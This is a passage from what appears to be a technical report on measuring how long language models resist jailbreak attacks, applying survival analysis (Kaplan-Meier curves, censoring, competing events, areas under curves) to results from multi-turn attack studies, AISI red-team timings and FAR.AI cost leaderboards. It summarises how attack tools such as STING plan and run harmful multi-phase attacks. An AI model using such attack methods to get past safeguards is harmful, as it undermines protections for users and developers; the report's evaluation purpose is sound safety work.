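| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

Chain of Attack drops from first place to third, and Crescendo rises from last to second, though its success rate changes little. On the other three models, Crescendo comes first under the common rules. ActorBreaker, which normally starts over with a different approach when a conversation fails, loses more from the tighter budget than from the stricter judging. The stricter judging removes most of FITD's successes, while the budget has little effect.

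Against GPT-4o, Crescendo's success rate unexpectedly rose from 74.2% to 79.3% when it was allowed fewer interactions. Extra interactions can't undo a success, so the rise must come from chance or from another difference between the two settings. With 159 requests, chance could easily produce a five-point difference. A tester can avoid this problem by recording one long run for each request and checking whether the attack had succeeded by 10 interactions and by 50, provided the attacker doesn't plan around the limit.

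The same interaction budget can also produce conversations of different lengths for defended and undefended systems. With up to three retries per turn, ten interactions can cover ten turns against a system that never refuses. Against a system that refuses every wording until the third retry, they end partway through the third turn. The defended system may therefore survive all ten interactions without facing a long conversation. That is a benefit if the attacker pays for each message, but it is not evidence of what would happen at turn 8. Recording both turns and interactions shows whether a system survived a long conversation or only repeated retries in a short one.

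Zhang and colleagues also used whole attack runs as steps. They combined the message-writing parts of Crescendo and X-Teaming with the same rules for retries and restarts, and ran each combination up to 15 times, dropping a request once it had succeeded. Crescendo's version reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while X-Teaming's climbed more slowly. The gap was clear after two runs but had almost disappeared after 15, so a comparison of the two depends on how many runs the tester counts.

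### What the horizon lets a tester see

The horizon limits both the number of successful attacks and the average number of turns they take. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 644 malicious tasks with five types of attack. It reports the ASR and "turn to success", the average number of attack turns over the successful attacks.

In Jiang and colleagues' tests against an agent built on the model Qwen-3, attacks they call intent hijacking took 4.6 turns on average, and attacks they call tool chaining took 8.5. They suggest that tool chaining is slower because it obtains one action at a time, while intent hijacking aims at the whole task. That may be right, but they also allowed 7 turns for intent hijacking and 20 for tool chaining. The averages cover only successful attacks, so they can't exceed these limits and can depend heavily on them even when nothing else changes.

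To see how much, take an imaginary attack with a constant hazard of 10% per turn, and a safeguard that halves it:

| Hazard per turn | Average T with no limit | ASR, limit of 7 | Turn to success, limit of 7 | ASR, limit of 20 | Turn to success, limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (undefended) | 10 | 52% | 3.6 | 88% | 7.2 |
| 5% (defended) | 20 | 30% | 3.8 | 64% | 8.8 |

Raising the limit from 7 to 20 doubles the undefended system's turn to success, from 3.6 to 7.2. The safeguard doubles the true average T but raises turn to success by only 0.2 turns at the shorter limit, because most of the runs it slows down go past turn 7 and the average leaves them out. The two averages are therefore not enough to determine whether the limits caused the difference on Qwen-3.

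For two of the attack types, Jiang and colleagues do better by plotting the attack success rate (ASR) against the number of turns allowed. In what they call task injection, GPT-4o's ASR climbs to about 80% at five turns, while Qwen-3's levels off at around 90% by turn three. Once a curve is flat, a few more turns of the same attack will probably add little, but if it is still climbing at the last turn, the tester has stopped too early to know in how many runs the attack would eventually succeed.

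Such a curve is the discovery curve F(t) if the tester makes it by cutting off the same runs at different points. If the tester does separate runs for each limit, the curve can look different, because an attacker that expects only three turns may hurry.

Jiang and colleagues also varied how many steps the attacker could use to optimise its messages. ASR rose more slowly with extra steps than with extra turns, and they conclude that turns matter more. But one turn and one optimisation step are different units. If ten optimisation steps take as much effort as one turn, a comparison at equal effort might favour optimisation steps.

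The paper's table of defences gives only attack success rates. A safety reminder in the instructions of an agent built on GPT-5.1 cut the success rate of intent hijacking from 59.8% to 20.7%, but the table doesn't show whether the reminder delayed the attacks that still succeeded.

### Expert hours and dollars

Human experts searching for a new attack may care little about the number of messages, so AISI counts their hours. The count also ends at a different event, when the experts find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Using that jailbreak afterwards may take a single message.

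AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to break the earlier one, using a weakness that was already public. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so the improvement is in how long an attack takes. That time also varies with the type of request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads AISI's red team (the people who play the attacker), contrasts five hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

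More recently, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber requests to GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported in 2026. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The six hours therefore apply to the safeguards before that update. They also don't show a decline from the seven hours for biology, because the requests were about cyber attacks.

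Each of these times comes from a single search, which the same team can't repeat afresh, just as it couldn't repeat a break-in to a control system. If search times followed an exponential distribution, the times for two equally strong systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more about one time in 20. AISI's comparison is also based on the fact that a public weakness was enough for one system and not for the other, but the factor of 40 is very rough.

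The hours also depend on the help the experts get. OpenAI says it gave AISI access to safeguard prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could probe others separately. An outsider would have none of this help, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts.

An hour of expert work can include a great deal of computing. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a session in which the red team used its own algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts before the attack succeeded. Developers search on a far larger scale. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it used over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single Nvidia A100 chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.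 That figure is the total for the search, so calculating a time to compromise would require knowing when the search first succeeded.

The nonprofit FAR.AI measures attack effort in dollars. Its testers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones for each model (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding a universal attack cost roughly $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost for those models is above $14,200. That figure is a lower bound, like the time recorded for a run that reaches its horizon without a compromise.

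The same search looks different when measured by the number of attacks tried. Random combination produced 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok, about one for every 16 attacks, and 18 on Gemini, about one for every 56. With expert guidance, 500 attacks produced 385 on Grok and 231 on Gemini. Guidance therefore raised the success rate on Grok twelvefold, which is more than the difference between the two models. The price of a jailbreak depends on who is searching and whether the expert's wages are included.

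GPT-5.6 Sol looks much harder to break when measured by the price of FAR.AI's search than by the time experts needed. According to the security company Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, OpenAI's system card says that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. The two results are compatible because OpenAI fixed the specific attacks that AISI reported, and FAR.AI searched only among combinations of published techniques. A price above $14,200 is good evidence that this kind of search is expensive, but an expert who can invent a new technique might still break the model in an afternoon.

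## Estimating the time when some runs never break

Tests that count turns usually give a mixture of exact values and lower bounds, as FAR.AI's search does, because some runs break and others reach the horizon first. Statisticians call a run that ends unbroken "censored". It has no T to average, but its lower bound is still useful.

Suppose a tester tries ten harmful requests against the same system with and without a safeguard, stopping each run at turn 10. Without the safeguard, eight runs break, at turns 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7, and two reach turn 10 without breaking. With it, three runs break, at turns 1, 2 and 3, and seven reach turn 10 without breaking.

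### Building the survival curve

The survival curve S(t) is the probability that a run is still unbroken after turn t, or 1 minus the discovery curve F(t). In symbols, the hazard at turn t is

$$h(t) = P(T = t \mid T \ge t)$$

To survive three turns, a run has to get through turn 1, then turn 2, then turn 3, so S(3) is the product of three chances. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, takes each chance from the runs that were still going at the time:

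$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t}\left(1 - \frac{d_u}{n_u}\right)$$

Here $n_u$ is the number of runs at risk at turn *u* (still going and not yet broken), and $d_u$ is the number of those that break at that turn.

In the undefended arm, one of the ten runs breaks at turn 1, so S(1) is 0.9. Nine runs are at risk at turn 2 and two of them break, which makes S(2) equal to 0.9 × 7/9, or 0.7. Two of the remaining seven break at turn 3, and 0.7 × 5/7 is 0.5. The other values follow in the same way:

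| Turn | Undefended: at risk | Broke | S(t) | Defended: at risk | Broke | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 0.7 | 9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.4 | 7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.3 | 7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 8 to 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 7 | 0 | 0.7 |

The undefended curve reaches 0.5 at turn 3, so the median T is 3. The defended curve never falls below 0.7, so its median is "not reached", which means only that it is more than 10 and could be as low as 11. A tester who wants a number for both systems can use a lower percentile, such as the 30th, which is turn 2 for the undefended system and turn 3 for the defended one.

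The estimated hazard at each turn is the number of runs that broke divided by the number at risk. In the undefended arm, it rises from 10% at turn 1 to 29% at turn 3, falls to zero at turn 6 and reaches 33% at turn 7. This pattern is weak evidence of how the hazard changes over time, because the 33% is one run out of three.

So far, the multiplication has given the same result as counting. Two of the ten undefended runs are unbroken at turn 10, and S(10) is 0.2. The two methods agree whenever every unbroken run reaches the same horizon, but they differ when runs stop early. Suppose the interface fails just after turn 3 in the run that would have broken at turn 7. Four runs instead of five are now at risk at turn 4. One breaks, which lowers S(4) to 0.5 × 3/4, or 0.375. Another breaks at turn 5, and the curve falls to 0.25 and stays there. The lost run counts as unbroken for the three turns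 it lasted. After that, its weight is split equally among the other four runs, so each counts for an eighth instead of a tenth.

Dropping the lost run and using only the other nine would bias the estimate, because an interface that fails at random cuts off long runs more often than short ones. If it fails on 5% of turns, a run that would break at turn 2 has a 90% chance of reaching that turn, while a run that would never break has only a 60% chance of reaching turn 10. If half the requests to a system break at turn 2 and half never do, dropping the interrupted runs raises the apparent ASR from 50% to 60%.

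Analyses that go beyond a curve are easier when each turn has its own row of data, with a 1 if the run broke on that turn and a 0 if it held. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this layout for a different event, the first time an agent chooses to claim instead of deferring. An agent that never claims has a 0 for every step. In the ten-request example, the undefended runs produce 47 rows with eight 1s, and the defended runs produce 76 rows with three 1s. A logistic regression on these rows can estimate how the hazard varies with the turn, the model or whether there is a safeguard.

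### Averaging only the attacks that worked

Average T was 3.4 turns for the eight undefended runs that broke and 2.0 for the three defended runs that broke. By these averages, the safeguard makes the system break about 40% sooner, even though it cut the number of broken runs from eight to three.

The average can fall even if no attack got faster. The requests that broke at turns 1, 2 and 3 with the safeguard may have broken at the same turns without it. In that case, the safeguard stopped the other five, which had taken 4.2 turns on average, and removing these slower attacks lowered the average. The two averages cover different sets of requests because the safeguard stopped some of them from breaking.

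The same average can improve when a change makes the system worse. If a modification left the eight undefended breaks as they were and caused the two surviving runs to break at turns 9 and 10, the average would rise from 3.4 to 4.6 turns, which looks like progress, but the ASR would rise from 80% to 100%.

Averages of this kind are common in attack papers. Examples include AgentLAB's turn to success and Owiredu-Ashley's mean jailbreak round of 1.25, calculated from the four runs out of 15 that broke. *AMT-X* (2026), which presents an automated multi-turn attack, reports an average of about 2.7 turns to success over all successful attacks. It also plots the average length of all attempts next to that of the successes, so readers can at least see the gap.

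Another option is to keep the unbroken runs and give each a T of 10. The averages are then 4.7 turns undefended and 7.6 defended, which puts the two arms in the right order. These averages fairly measure the number of turns survived out of ten, and they equal the areas under the two survival curves. They aren't average times to compromise, because they treat seven defended runs as if they had broken at turn 10. A survival curve drawn from data coded this way would drop to zero at the last turn in both arms. The comparison also depends on when the tester stopped. If the tester had allowed 100 turns and nothing more had broken, the averages would be 22.7 and 70.6, and the defended system would seem to last 3.1 times as long as the undefended one instead of 1.6 times.

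*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measures time by counting the attack strategies tried against an agent. When every strategy fails, it sets the time to infinity rather than inventing a finite value. Curves and medians still work with this convention. The median of the ten defended runs is infinite, which correctly indicates that the test ended before reaching the median. The mean isn't useful, because a single infinite time makes it infinite.

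The tester has to assume something about the turns that nobody ran to get a finite mean. With a constant hazard, the estimate is the total number of turns run divided by the number of breaks, which gives 47/8 = 5.9 turns for the undefended system and 76/3 = 25 turns for the defended one. The defended estimate is two and a half times as long as the longest run in the test. It would also be hard to justify, because all three breaks came in the first three turns and the other seven runs then held for another 49 turns in total.

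Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, deal with an extreme case of the same problem. They count how many replies a model generates before one is unsafe. If the model rarely gives unsafe replies, even the largest practical sample may not contain one. They therefore predict a lower bound on the count instead of estimating its average.

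### Ten attempts at the same prompt

Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, drew Kaplan-Meier curves for three models small enough to run on a laptop. The attacks were 60 HarmBench prompts, 20 each on misinformation, illegal activities and general harm. Topol sent each prompt unchanged up to ten times, always in a fresh conversation, so the study measures survival time in retries rather than turns. Topol stopped at the first reply that a judge model classed as a jailbreak. A reply that refused the overall goal still counted if it gave specific steps towards it.

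| Model | Prompts that broke it | S(5) | S(10) | Median as listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 10% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 52% | 0.57 | 0.48 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 7% | 0.97 | 0.93 | 6 |

Phi-3 Mini is the weakest model. Log-rank tests, which compare whole survival curves, show that it differs significantly from both Llama and Qwen (p < 0.0001 for each), but Llama and Qwen don't differ significantly from each other (p = 0.48). Much of the gap comes from misinformation, where 16 of the 20 prompts broke Phi-3, three broke Qwen and one broke Llama. On illegal activities, no pair of models differed significantly. On general harm, Qwen did better than Llama (p = 0.037), but this is weak evidence because it is one of nine tests by category.

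The listed medians can't be right for the full set of prompts. A model has a survival median only if at least half of the prompts break it, and only six of the 60 ever broke Llama. Llama's median is therefore more than ten attempts, and the listed 2 can only be the median of those six prompts. According to Topol's caption, a dash means that more than half of the prompts are censored, but the only dash is for Qwen on general harm, where no prompt broke the model and there was nothing to take a median of.

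Phi-3's listed median of 2 has the same fault. Its survival curve shows that fewer than half of the prompts had broken the model by attempt 5 and more than half had by attempt 10, so the correct median is from 6 to 10. The listed medians are the same for Llama and Phi-3, though Llama withstood 90% of the prompts and Phi-3 withstood 48%. Topol also contrasts Phi-3's median of 1 on misinformation with Llama's 7, but the 7 comes from a single prompt. These problems don't affect the survival curves or the log-rank tests, which use all 60 prompts.

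Phi-3's hazard falls over successive attempts. In the first five attempts, 26 of the 60 prompts broke it, and in the next five only 5 of the remaining 34 did. Topol suggests that guardrails weaken during the early attempts and that resetting the context might help. But every attempt started in a fresh conversation, so nothing carried over from one to the next. More likely, the hazard fell because the easy prompts succeeded first. Topol also proposes that a model with a high success rate and a quickly falling hazard may suit brief, monitored interactions. That seems backwards, because a brief interaction consists of the early attempts, when such a model is weakest.

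The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, disagreed with human labels in 17.1% of 749 cases from another dataset, and a further 6.4% were inconclusive. Its false-alarm rate on these models' refusals must be much lower than 17%, because independent errors at that rate would make about 85% of prompts that never really succeed appear to succeed within ten attempts, and the tested Llama model's figure is only 10%. But a false-alarm rate of 1% would be enough to produce that 10% without any real jailbreaks. Producing Phi-3's 52% this way would take a rate of about 7%, so the finding that Phi-3 is weaker is more reliable than the exact rates for the other two models.

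Topol lists as a limitation the assumption that censoring is non-informative, which means roughly that the censored prompts would have gone on to succeed as often as others that had lasted equally long. This assumption matters when runs stop early, but it hardly matters for curves that end at attempt 10, because every unbroken prompt got all ten attempts.

### Runs that stop early

A run can stop before the horizon because the attacker model refuses to write the next message, a filter closes the session, the conversation fills the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once), or the interface fails. Piovani, Nikolopoulos and Bonovas (2021) explain in *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* that censoring a case at the point where it stops is valid only if it has the same future risk as the cases that continue.

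An interface failure usually meets this condition, provided the outage is unrelated to the conversation. But some apparent failures depend on what was said. For example, a provider's safety filter might return an error code, and a long reply is more likely to time out than a short refusal.

Refusals by the attacker are harder to handle. They can become more frequent as a conversation goes on. In *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026), one attacker model's refusal rate rose from 8% at turn 2 to 54% at turn 4. The attacker may also refuse the same requests that the target would have refused, in which case the runs that continue are easier to break than those that stopped and can't represent them. Owiredu-Ashley ends a run after two attacker refusals in a row but counts a single refusal as a round, so the system is recorded as surviving a message that nobody sent. A real attacker wouldn't have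 this problem, so the tester should have the attacker try again, or switch to a different attacker, and not count the lost turn.

When a run ends because the context window is full, how to interpret it depends on whether the deployed product has the same limit. If it does, the conversation would end there for a real attacker too. If the tester gave the model a smaller window, the limit is an artefact of the test and will mostly cut off the runs with the longest replies. A safeguard that makes the system explain its refusals at length could have many runs cut short this way.

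When only a few runs are in doubt, the tester can calculate the result twice, first as if each had broken on the next turn and then as if each had lasted to the horizon. Two doubtful runs in 100 can change the ASR by at most two percentage points. With 30 doubtful runs, the conclusion will depend on what the tester assumes about them.

A horizon that varies between requests can complicate the estimate. *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (2021) distinguishes censoring that is completely independent of the outcome from censoring that is independent only among cases with the same known characteristics. If a tester can run 50 turns for only some requests and chooses them at random, the censoring is completely independent. If the extra turns go to the requests that look hardest, the censoring is at best independent among requests that look equally hard, and the tester needs to estimate separate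 curves for hard and easy requests before combining them.

### When the safeguard closes the session

A safeguard may be designed to close the session. A closed session can't produce a harmful reply, so the closure is what statisticians call a competing event, one that makes the event of interest impossible. In a study of cancer relapse, a death in a traffic accident is a competing event.

In a variation on the example of ten defended runs, three still break, at turns 1, 2 and 3, but only one of the seven that never break reaches turn 10. The filter closes the other six just after turn 2. If the tester censors those six, S(2) is still 0.8, but only two runs are at risk at turn 3. One of them breaks, so the curve falls by half to 0.4 and stays there.

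According to this estimate, 60% of defended runs break within ten turns, although only three out of ten runs did. The median is now 3 turns, the same as without the safeguard, and at turn 3 the defended curve is below the undefended one, at 0.4 against 0.5.

The 60% estimates how often the system would have broken if the filter had closed no sessions. Kaplan-Meier assumes that the six closed sessions would have broken at the same rate as the two open ones, and the estimate is valid only if that is true. The data can't confirm this, as *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* points out for the equivalent assumption about patients. A good filter closes the sessions closest to breaking, which would make 60% too low. A filter that reacts to crude wording might close mostly clumsy attacks that would have failed anyway, which would make 60% too high.

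To find out how many runs break with the filter at work, the tester needs the cumulative incidence curve. It adds up, turn by turn, the chance that a run is still open and unbroken multiplied by the chance that it then breaks:

$$F_b(t) = \sum_{u=1}^{t} Q(u-1)\,\frac{d_u}{n_u}$$

Q(u − 1) is the estimated probability that a run has neither broken nor closed by the end of the previous turn. In the example, the three terms are 1 × 1/10, 0.9 × 1/9 and 0.2 × 1/2, each equal to 0.1, so the curve ends at 30%, which matches the 3 of 10 runs that broke. A second curve, for closures, rises to 60%, and the remaining 10% is the run that was still open at turn 10.

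Austin, Lee and Fine (2016), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, recommend this curve over one minus the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which is biased upwards when there are competing events. The bias can be large. *Lessons learned*, an analysis of hospital patients, estimated the risk of death within 30 days at 37% when ignoring discharge as a competing event and 24% when accounting for it.

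If closed sessions stay closed, a simpler method is to count them as unbroken through the end of the follow-up period. Piovani and colleagues consider a study of COVID-19 patients in which the event is mechanical ventilation or death in hospital within 28 days. Patients who go home have recovered and are very unlikely to relapse in that time, so the analysis should count them as free of the event up to day 28 rather than censor them on the day they leave. Counting the six closed sessions as unbroken up to turn 10 brings S(10) back to 0.7.

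However, an attacker whose session closes may open another one. The 30% is then the risk per session, and a message count that spans all sessions should continue past the closure. The tester also has to open a new session and continue until the message budget runs out.

*A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (2018) distinguishes the total effect of a treatment from the direct effect that doesn't work through the competing event. The filter's total effect includes the attacks it stops by closing sessions, and a developer needs this effect to decide whether to ship the filter. The direct effect matters to someone who wants to know whether the model behind the filter has become harder to break. Censoring the closed sessions is a risky way to estimate the direct effect, because it relies on an assumption about what would have happened in them. It is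 safer to have the filter log each decision to close a session but leave the session open, so that the tester can see what happens next.

A filter that ended every session before the first reply would reduce the cumulative incidence of compromise to zero, but it would also make the chatbot useless. The total effect on compromises doesn't measure that loss, so the tester should also publish the curve for closures and run harmless conversations through the same filter to see how many it closes.

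## Areas under the curve

A survival curve has a value for every step of the test. Testers who want a single number often report an area instead, which can mean the area under the survival curve, the area under the discovery curve, or the average of a graded safety score over the turns of a run. For the ten requests in the earlier example, with and without the safeguard, these areas are:

| Area under | A high value means | Undefended | Defended |
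|---|---|---|---|
| Survival curve | Few compromises, or late ones | 4.7 turns | 7.6 turns |
| Discovery curve | Many compromises, or early ones | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| Graded safety score | Safe replies on average | 0.39 to 0.92 | 0.73 to 0.97 |

The ranges in the bottom row come from different rules for scoring the turns after a compromise. (Machine-learning papers also use "AUC", for area under the curve, to describe how well a score separates two classes. That area has nothing to do with time.)

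### The survival curve

The survival curve can be drawn as bars one turn wide, each as tall as the share of runs still unbroken when that turn begins. The first bar has height S(0), which is 1, and the last has height S(H − 1). The total area of the bars is the average of T, with any value above H counted as H.

To see why, take a single run and go through t = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to H − 1, writing a 1 if the run is still unbroken after turn t and a 0 if it isn't. A run that breaks at turn 4 gets a 1 at t = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which makes four. A run that reaches turn 10 unbroken gets ten. The number of 1s is therefore the smaller of T and H. Averaged over all the runs, the 1s and 0s at each t give S(t), so

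$$E[\min(T,H)] = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} P(T>t) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} S(t)$$

The area under the curve is the restricted mean time to compromise. For the undefended arm it is 1 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2, or 4.7 turns. For the defended arm it is 1 + 0.9 + 0.8 plus seven times 0.7, or 7.6 turns.

Simple averaging gave the same numbers earlier, but it doesn't work when some runs are cut short. In the variation where the interface failed after turn 3 of one undefended run, the area under the Kaplan-Meier curve is 4.725 turns, very close to the 4.7 from the complete data.

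The restricted mean also distinguishes System A from System B, the two examples at the start of the report that both had an ASR of 80% at ten turns. It is 2.95 turns for System A, which mostly broke at turn 1, and 9.05 turns for System B, which mostly broke at turn 9.

Very different curves can have the same area. If half the runs against one system break it at turn 1 and the rest never do, its restricted mean over ten turns is 5.5. A second system has the same mean if half the runs break it at turn 5 and the other half at turn 6. An attacker with ten turns fails half the time against the first system but always succeeds against the second, so a tester should publish F(H) next to the area.

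A smaller limitation of the restricted mean is that a run that breaks at turn 10, the horizon, counts the same as a run that never breaks. Both add ten turns to the total, so a safeguard that stopped only the attacks that succeed at turn 10 would leave the restricted mean unchanged.

### The discovery curve

*Helpful to a Fault* uses the area under the discovery curve to compare AI agents. Its testing program, STING, starts with a harmful task from AgentHarm, a set of tasks for agents that can use software tools. One language model writes a plan that divides the task into phases, and another talks with the agent and tries to get it to complete them. After each reply, one judge checks for a refusal. If there is none, a second judge decides whether the current phase is complete. The agent counts as compromised once it has completed every phase of a plan. Each plan gets at most ten turns, and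 if it fails, STING tries another, up to ten plans in total.

These plans are the strategies that the clock counts, so T is 3 if the third one succeeds, however many turns it took. The paper sums the discovery curve over the strategies and calls the result Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery (RMJD):

$$\text{RMJD}(H) = \sum_{s=1}^{H} F(s)$$

If we treat each turn of the running example as a step, RMJD is 6.1 without the safeguard and 2.7 with it. RMJD is 7.85 for System A and 1.75 for System B.

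The paper describes RMJD as an analogue of restricted mean time lost, a medical statistic equal to H minus the restricted mean time. On a continuous clock the two areas would be equal. On a clock with whole steps they differ, because a run that breaks at step k adds H − k to the time lost but H − k + 1 to RMJD, which also counts the step of the break. Every broken run therefore adds one extra step, and the average of those extras is the share of runs that broke:

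$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} F(t) = \bigl(H - E[\min(T,H)]\bigr) + F(H)$$

In the example, the time lost is 10 − 4.7 = 5.3 turns undefended and 10 − 7.6 = 2.4 defended. Adding F(10), which is 0.8 and 0.3 respectively, gives 6.1 and 2.7. Standard survival software will report 5.3 where STING's formula gives 6.1, so anyone comparing published figures has to check which definition each one uses. RMJD does have the advantage of distinguishing a run that breaks at step 10, which adds 1 to its total, from a run that never breaks, which adds nothing.

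STING ran 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways, against five models released in 2025. The harm scores below show how many of a task's hand-written checks the agent satisfied in its most harmful attempt. The attack success rate (ASR) is the average of the rates with and without hints about which tools to use.

| Model | Harm score, single prompt | Harm score, 5 strategies | Harm score, 10 strategies | ASR, 10 strategies |
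|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 | 29% |

The discovery curves rank the models in the same order at every number of strategies, with Qwen3-Next the easiest to break and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the hardest. RMJD must therefore rank them the same way, because a curve that is higher at every step has a larger area. The area can also show how early the successes came. An ASR of 68% after ten strategies gives an RMJD of 0.68 if every success came on the tenth strategy, and 6.8 if every success came on the first. The measure is most useful for models whose final success rates are close together, as the paper points out, or whose curves cross.

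Human reviewers mostly agreed with the judges' decisions in the samples they checked. When the phase judge marked a phase complete, it was right 99% of the time, and it identified 94% of the phases that were complete. Judging errors are therefore unlikely to explain differences as large as the one between Qwen3-Next and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

RMJD depends on the attacker as well as the model being attacked. Using a weaker model to write the plans lowered Qwen3-Next's average harm score from 69.7 to 58.8, while weakening the other parts of STING changed it by less than three points. Better plans would presumably raise the discovery curve too, so RMJD values from different plan-writing models aren't comparable.

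Areas under the curve aren't comparable when they cover different numbers of attempts. STING broke GPT-5.1 on 44% of prompts in English and on 77% in at least one of seven languages. But an attacker who tries all seven languages gets up to 70 attempts instead of ten, and 60 more attempts in English would probably have produced some of the same rise. The paper doesn't separate the effect of language from the effect of extra attempts. Extending the English test to 70 strategies would separate them.

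### Rectangles, trapezoids and discounts

RMJD grows with the number of steps, so some testers divide the area by the length of the test. Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Remember, Retry*, compare their automated attacker, R³, with three older ones in this way. They report a normalised area by the rectangle rule, another by the trapezoid rule, and a discounted area with a factor of 0.95 that gives earlier queries more weight. The appendix describes these areas in words. The usual formula for the rectangle rule is

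$$A_{\text{rect}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} F(t)$$

The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines. If the curve starts at turn 1, it has H − 1 intervals:

$$A_{\text{trap}} = \frac{1}{H-1}\sum_{t=1}^{H-1}\frac{F(t)+F(t+1)}{2}$$

If the curve starts at turn 0, where F is zero, the sum starts at t = 0 and the divisor is H. The discounted area is

$$A_{\text{disc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} 0.95^{\,t-1}F(t)$$

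The discounted values that Novikova and colleagues report go as high as 5.17, so they must be sums and not averages. (They may have discounted the first query as well, which would make every value 5% lower.) The running example gives:

| Rule | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Trapezoids from turn 1 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Trapezoids from turn 0 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Restricted mean time lost, divided by 10 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
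| Discounted sum | 4.64 | 2.11 |

With ten runs per arm, four ways of calculating the normalised area for the undefended system give values from 0.53 to 0.63, and none is a mistake. The trapezoid rule suits a quantity that changes smoothly between measurements, but a system can only be compromised at a turn, so the rule's sloping lines don't correspond to anything in the test. The trapezoid value from turn 0 is exactly halfway between the rectangle value and the normalised time lost. With 100 turns instead of ten, these differences would hardly matter.

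Novikova and colleagues report trapezoid areas that are either equal to their rectangle areas or 0.01 larger. This suggests that the curve starts at query 1, because starting at query 0 would have made the trapezoid areas smaller than the rectangle areas. The reported areas would also fit a rectangle rule that uses the height at the left of each interval.

Discounting gives early successes more weight relative to late ones. Over 20 queries, an attack that succeeds at query 1 adds 20 to the plain sum and one that succeeds at query 10 adds 11, a ratio of 1.8. With a discount factor of 0.95 per query, they add 12.8 and 5.4, a ratio of 2.4. The extra weight makes sense if early compromises are worse, perhaps because many attackers give up quickly, but the factor is a choice, and another tester could justify 0.8.

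The choice affects how far ahead R³ appears to be. Against the larger model of each of three families, on a set of 15 tasks, its results compare with those of GOAT as follows (the success rates are averages over the three models):

| Measure | R³ | GOAT | R³'s lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate at the end | 55.6% | 42.2% | 32% |
| Rectangle area | 0.43 | 0.39 | about 10% |
| Discounted area | 4.97 | 4.80 | 4% |

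R³ eventually breaks more tasks, but GOAT succeeds sooner. The areas imply that successes came at about query 2 or 3 on average for GOAT and query 5 or 6 for R³. Someone who cares about the first few messages could reasonably call the two attackers equal. The differences in area between them are also small compared with the variation between models. For R³, the standard deviation across models is 0.08 for the rectangle area and 1.07 for the discounted area.

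The horizontal axis of these curves shows queries per run. A task counts as broken by query 8 if any of five separate runs has broken it by then, so the attacker may have sent 40 messages. The area therefore describes the fastest of five runs and can't be compared with RMJD from a test that made one run per request.

Success rates at different turn counts don't always form a discovery curve. Hu and colleagues report success rates on the SafeMT benchmark for dialogues of two, four, six and eight turns. For their untrained 3B model (3 billion parameters), the rates are 25.6%, 41.9%, 38.4% and 33.5%. These rates fall after four turns, which a discovery curve can't do. The area under these four points would be an average over dialogues of different lengths, unrelated to T.

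### Graded scores

A judge can also give each reply a safety score, say from 0 for a total failure to 1 for a perfectly safe reply. Writing the score at turn t as $g_t$, the area for one run is the average

$$A_{\text{graded}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} g_t$$

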